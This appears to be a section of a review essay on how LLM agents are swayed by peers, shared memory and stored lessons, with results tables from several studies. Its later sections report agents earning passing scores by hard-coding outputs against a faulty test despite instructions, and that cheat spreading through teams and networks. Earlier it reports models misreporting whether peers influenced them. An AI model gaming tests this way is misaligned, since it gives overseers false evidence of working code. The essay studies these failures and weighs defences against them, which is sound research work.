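Some of this is good judgment, though. Suppose a question has four options, and treat the six agents as one source because they always agree. After the source gets five out of five right, B might estimate that it is right 6 times out of 7. Its next choice then makes the chosen option 18 times as likely as before, relative to any other. An ideal receiver would usually follow it, and would be wrong here only because the researchers made a reliable source fail this time. After five wrong answers, the estimate is 1 in 7, and the source's support makes an option half as likely as before, relative to any other. An ideal receiver would then drop an answer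 the source supported only if it already thought another option at least half as likely as that answer. That probably doesn't justify Llama 3 dropping 70% of its right answers.

A model that ignored what other agents told it would keep all its right answers but miss every correction. The next table compares these two effects for agents without a history.

| Model | Accepted a correction | Dropped a right answer |
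|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 98.7% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | 56.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 35.9% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 29.0% | 10.0% |

The small Qwen2 accepted almost any message and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 almost none, so neither distinguished much between good and bad messages. The largest Llama 3.1 accepted corrections nearly three times as often as errors, but it accepted only 29% of the corrections. The large Qwen2 accepted more than half of the corrections, but only about twice as often as errors.

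Weng and colleagues tried two changes to the instructions. Telling the models to think independently made them keep more of their right answers but accept fewer corrections. Asking them to check their answers halved the rate at which Llama 3 dropped right answers in both versions with a history. But it raised the rate at which the large Qwen2 followed agents that had been right before and were now wrong, from 30.5% to 45.0%.

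Unanimity mattered more than the length of the history. Llama 3's rate of dropping right answers in the last version fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when only three of the six agents agreed. Cutting the history from five questions to one lowered the rate by only about 7 percentage points. But a single dissenter did not always help, and in one test it made Qwen2 more likely to drop a right answer.

Asking a model whether others influenced it is an unreliable check. In a sample of cases where the models had followed the group, Llama 3 reported the influence in 160 of 254 and Qwen2 in 7 of 260. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

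### Does a track record help?

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, varied the history more finely. Their benchmark, KAIROS, first records a model's own answer to each question, then builds a quiz round in which three to six peers either repeat that answer or contradict it. The model also sees four earlier rounds, in which the peers agreed with it anywhere from never to always.

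These are the results for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, the largest of the five models tested.

| What the peers do now | What the table measures | Never agreed before | Always agreed before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the model's right answer | Model keeps it | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Give the most plausible wrong answer | Model keeps its right answer | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Give the least plausible wrong answer | Model keeps its right answer | 73.6% | 51.2% |
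| Give the right answer when the model was wrong | Model accepts the correction | 67.1% | 72.5% |

A history of agreement made the model about 5 points more likely to accept a correction, but 13 to 22 points more likely to accept an error.

However, the history shows only how often a peer agreed with the model, so a peer that shared all the model's mistakes would have a perfect record. The record also doesn't predict whether a peer is right in the current round, because the benchmark sets each peer's behavior at random, and every peer is right one time in three. KAIROS therefore shows that a record sways the model, but cannot show whether the model could make good use of a record that did predict whether a peer was right.

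Song and colleagues then trained the models in several ways. The table gives average accuracy over the five models and four kinds of question.

| Training | Answering alone | Answering with peers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 52% |
| Imitating prepared right answers | 54% | 45% |
| GRPO with peers in the context | 66% | 61% |

Training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards right answers, made the models better at answering the questions. But their scores still dropped by about 5 points when peers were present, so on average they became no better at resisting bad advice.

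Including peers in the training did affect accuracy. On reasoning questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 81% alone after GRPO without peers, but only 66% with peers present. After GRPO with peers, it scored 74% alone and 73% with them. Training with peers seems to have made the model more accurate in their presence but less accurate alone. The training gave the model no reason to learn which peers to believe, since their records were uninformative.

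*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) describes training models to judge peers from past interactions. In one test, a model had to pick out the reliable peer among four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, most models chose correctly more than 90% of the time. On GPQA, a set of much harder science questions, strong models such as GPT-5-mini still scored over 85%, but Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored only 40% to 52.5%. These small models improved during training. They may do worse on hard questions because they can't tell which of the earlier answers were right. If so, they will have the most trouble choosing an adviser on the subjects where they most need help.

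An agent can also check a peer, and *Trust Between AI Agents* measures trust by how much of a limited budget a model uses to do so. In tests of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, those that came to trust a reliable teammate checked it less, then checked it more again after it failed. The model that formed trust fastest won every adverse scenario. For the model that never formed trust, 99% of the life it lost in the game came from the penalty for indecision. The models' ranking depends on how harmful delay is, so a team that handles medication might do better with a slower, more suspicious agent.

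### Stored experience and its errors

Unlike a single message, a stored example can mislead an agent every time a similar task comes up. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that look up their most similar past tasks and use them as examples. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on computer networks. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

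It helps when the stored output is right. When it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error, and if it then stores the new run, later tasks can pick up the error from there. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time after retrieving a right example and 30% of the time after a wrong one, and retrieves at random from its recent runs. If it stores every run, its success rate x settles where

x = 0.8x + 0.3(1 − x)

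which gives 60%, even if every example was right at the start. If a reviewer admits 90% of the right runs and 20% of the wrong ones, the rate settles at about 77%. If the reviewer lets 70% of the wrong ones through, it settles at about 65%.

Xiong and colleagues compared several ways to manage the memory. In some, a language model judged which runs to store. In others, the researchers used the answer key to choose, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. They also tested deleting a record once an agent had retrieved it a minimum number of times, if the tasks that used it had gone badly on average.

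| What the memory contains | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of 100 or 180 examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, with deletion by results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Runs that matched the answer key | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with deletion by results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

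Storing everything was worse than learning nothing new, though only slightly for the network agent. Deletion helped all three agents when the judge was accurate, but it hurt two of them when the judge was a language model, because the model sometimes removed good examples. The best results rely on an answer key, which a working agent would rarely have.

Some records looked relevant but did not help, because the new task resembled the old one but needed a different output. These records are correct, so checking them when they are stored cannot catch the problem, but deleting records based on the agent's results when it uses them can.

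When Xiong and colleagues used the answer key to choose which records to store, deleting rarely used records cut the memory by 60% to 83%, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. They also combined the two kinds of deletion. Their printed formula deletes only records that fail both tests, but the combination left smaller memories than either test alone, so the experiments probably deleted records that failed at least one.

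These agents read only their own past runs. With a shared memory, the same process could spread one agent's error to all of them, even if no agent lied. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) makes this point about memories that agents write for themselves, and notes that a defense designed to catch an attacker does not limit such errors. It also cites a finding that the best models score only about 55% at noticing that a memory is no longer valid, so a robot can't be relied on to question an old note about a blocked corridor.

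### Checking a lesson before using it

In *Agent KB*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2025) built a store of general lessons, drawn from records of past tasks, that agents running on different software can share. One agent had to measure the distance between the first two atoms in a protein file, but measured atoms of the surrounding solvent instead. With lessons from the store, it skipped the solvent lines and checked that the distance was plausible for a chemical bond.

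An agent consults the store twice, once to plan and once to correct its first attempt. What it retrieves must then pass a disagreement gate, which is meant to let through only coherent updates so that lessons from another system don't disrupt sound reasoning. This aim is sensible, but the gate could block the corrections an agent most needs, as other filters that reject surprising messages can. It could also let through a false lesson that fits the agent's plan.

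The published results don't show how well the gate works, because none of them tests it separately. Tang and colleagues' ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time, cover the retrieval method and the feedback stage. In an earlier version of the paper, removing the module that refines retrieved lessons lowered success on the hardest tasks by 3.85 percentage points, or one task out of 26.

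The headline gain also overstates the store's effect. Success on GAIA, a test for general assistants, rose from 55.2% to 73.9%, but the first figure is for one attempt and the second counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The earlier version reports that, with three attempts, GPT-4.1 solved 68.5% of tasks without the store and 73.9% with it. About 5 of the nearly 19 points therefore came from the store and the changes that accompanied it, and the rest came from the extra attempts.

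Another method has agents review each other's lessons. In *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), two agents separately review each candidate lesson, which enters memory only if both approve. If each wrongly approves 20% of bad lessons, both will approve 4% of them if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they always make the same mistakes. The paper acknowledges that unanimity does not guarantee correctness. The reviewers judge each lesson by what happened in past attempts, without trying it out, and they also read older memories, which may contain errors.

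A shared store also needs rules about who may write to it and who may read which notes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes systems that enforce such rules and log every change. It argues that checking each agent separately is not enough if the store can carry corrupted notes between them. Someone who finds a false note can use the log to trace which robot wrote it and, if the log also records reading, which robots read it.

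### A cheat that works

All these checks test, in some way, whether information is right or useful, so they become less reliable when the measure of success is faulty. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents and six frontier models. The experiments concern reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

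Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests it could see was wrong. Suppose the task is to square a number, and the test expects 3 squared to be 8. Correct code returns 9 and fails, so an agent can pass only by cheating, with code that returns 8 for that one input. The instructions prohibited this and required agents to report a task they could not complete as specified.

Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' previous submissions. The record labeled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not. The results below come from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

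| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No record, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat cheated themselves. The reviewer labeled each cheat but left it where other agents could read it. In the experiments with automatic labels, most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

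Vaid offers two explanations, and the evidence supports both. The first is that agents take acceptance as permission to cheat. When single agents read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen any cheat. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. The second is that agents learn how to cheat from the record. No correct program could pass the faulty test, but agents could see code that did in a teammate's cheat. This would explain why a rejected cheat still spread.

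Models differed greatly. The next table shows how the share of cheating agents changed with the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A model's resistance to copying cheats in one setting may therefore not carry over to another. The first 14 experiments, which included about 80% of the agents, used only GPT-5.6 Luna, so the detailed findings describe that model best.

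### How far the cheating spread

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, this time without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

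Agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbors in later rounds, so part of this gap may have other causes. In a separate experiment, for example, seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test was enough to make 14% of agents cheat. The experiments that varied only the contents of the record are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating.

The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem within one conversation. With an empty record for the second problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, and no agent in the networks cheated on the second problem. The notes seem to have passed on little of the habit. A store that kept the cheating code itself, as Xiong and colleagues'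 agents kept past runs, might pass on more.

Warnings helped if they came early. In one experiment, an honest agent identified the faulty test and stated the rule in the team's chat. Afterwards, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted. With one unlabeled cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The warning's location also mattered, since a note in the record above an honest agent's code made almost no difference. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings from the honest agents and 30% without them.

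### When the filter favors the cheat

A filter that tests only whether information works will accept a cheat that passes its test. Suppose a shared memory deletes records that do badly on the visible tests. On the faulty problems, honest code always fails those tests and the cheat always passes, so the memory would delete the honest examples and keep the cheat. *XferAgent*'s rule, which scores a shared experience by how well the tasks that used it went, could fail in the same way, as could a model that trains on its peers' answers whenever a verifier approves them.

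Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, which the agents cannot see. This works if the hidden tests cover the same case correctly. In the squaring example, a hidden test that 3 squared is 9 would expose the cheat, but tests on other numbers would not, because the code squares those correctly. If the same person wrote both sets of tests from the same mistaken notes, the hidden tests may contain the same error.

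The receiver could also check how the code reaches its result. Special rules for single inputs are easy to spot in a short program, and the AI reviewer spotted nearly all of them. The results suggest that a system should run this check before teammates can see the code, since a cheat that stays in the record can spread even after the system has rejected it. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. Removing them should at least keep later agents from seeing a working example, but agents that have already read one may still use it.
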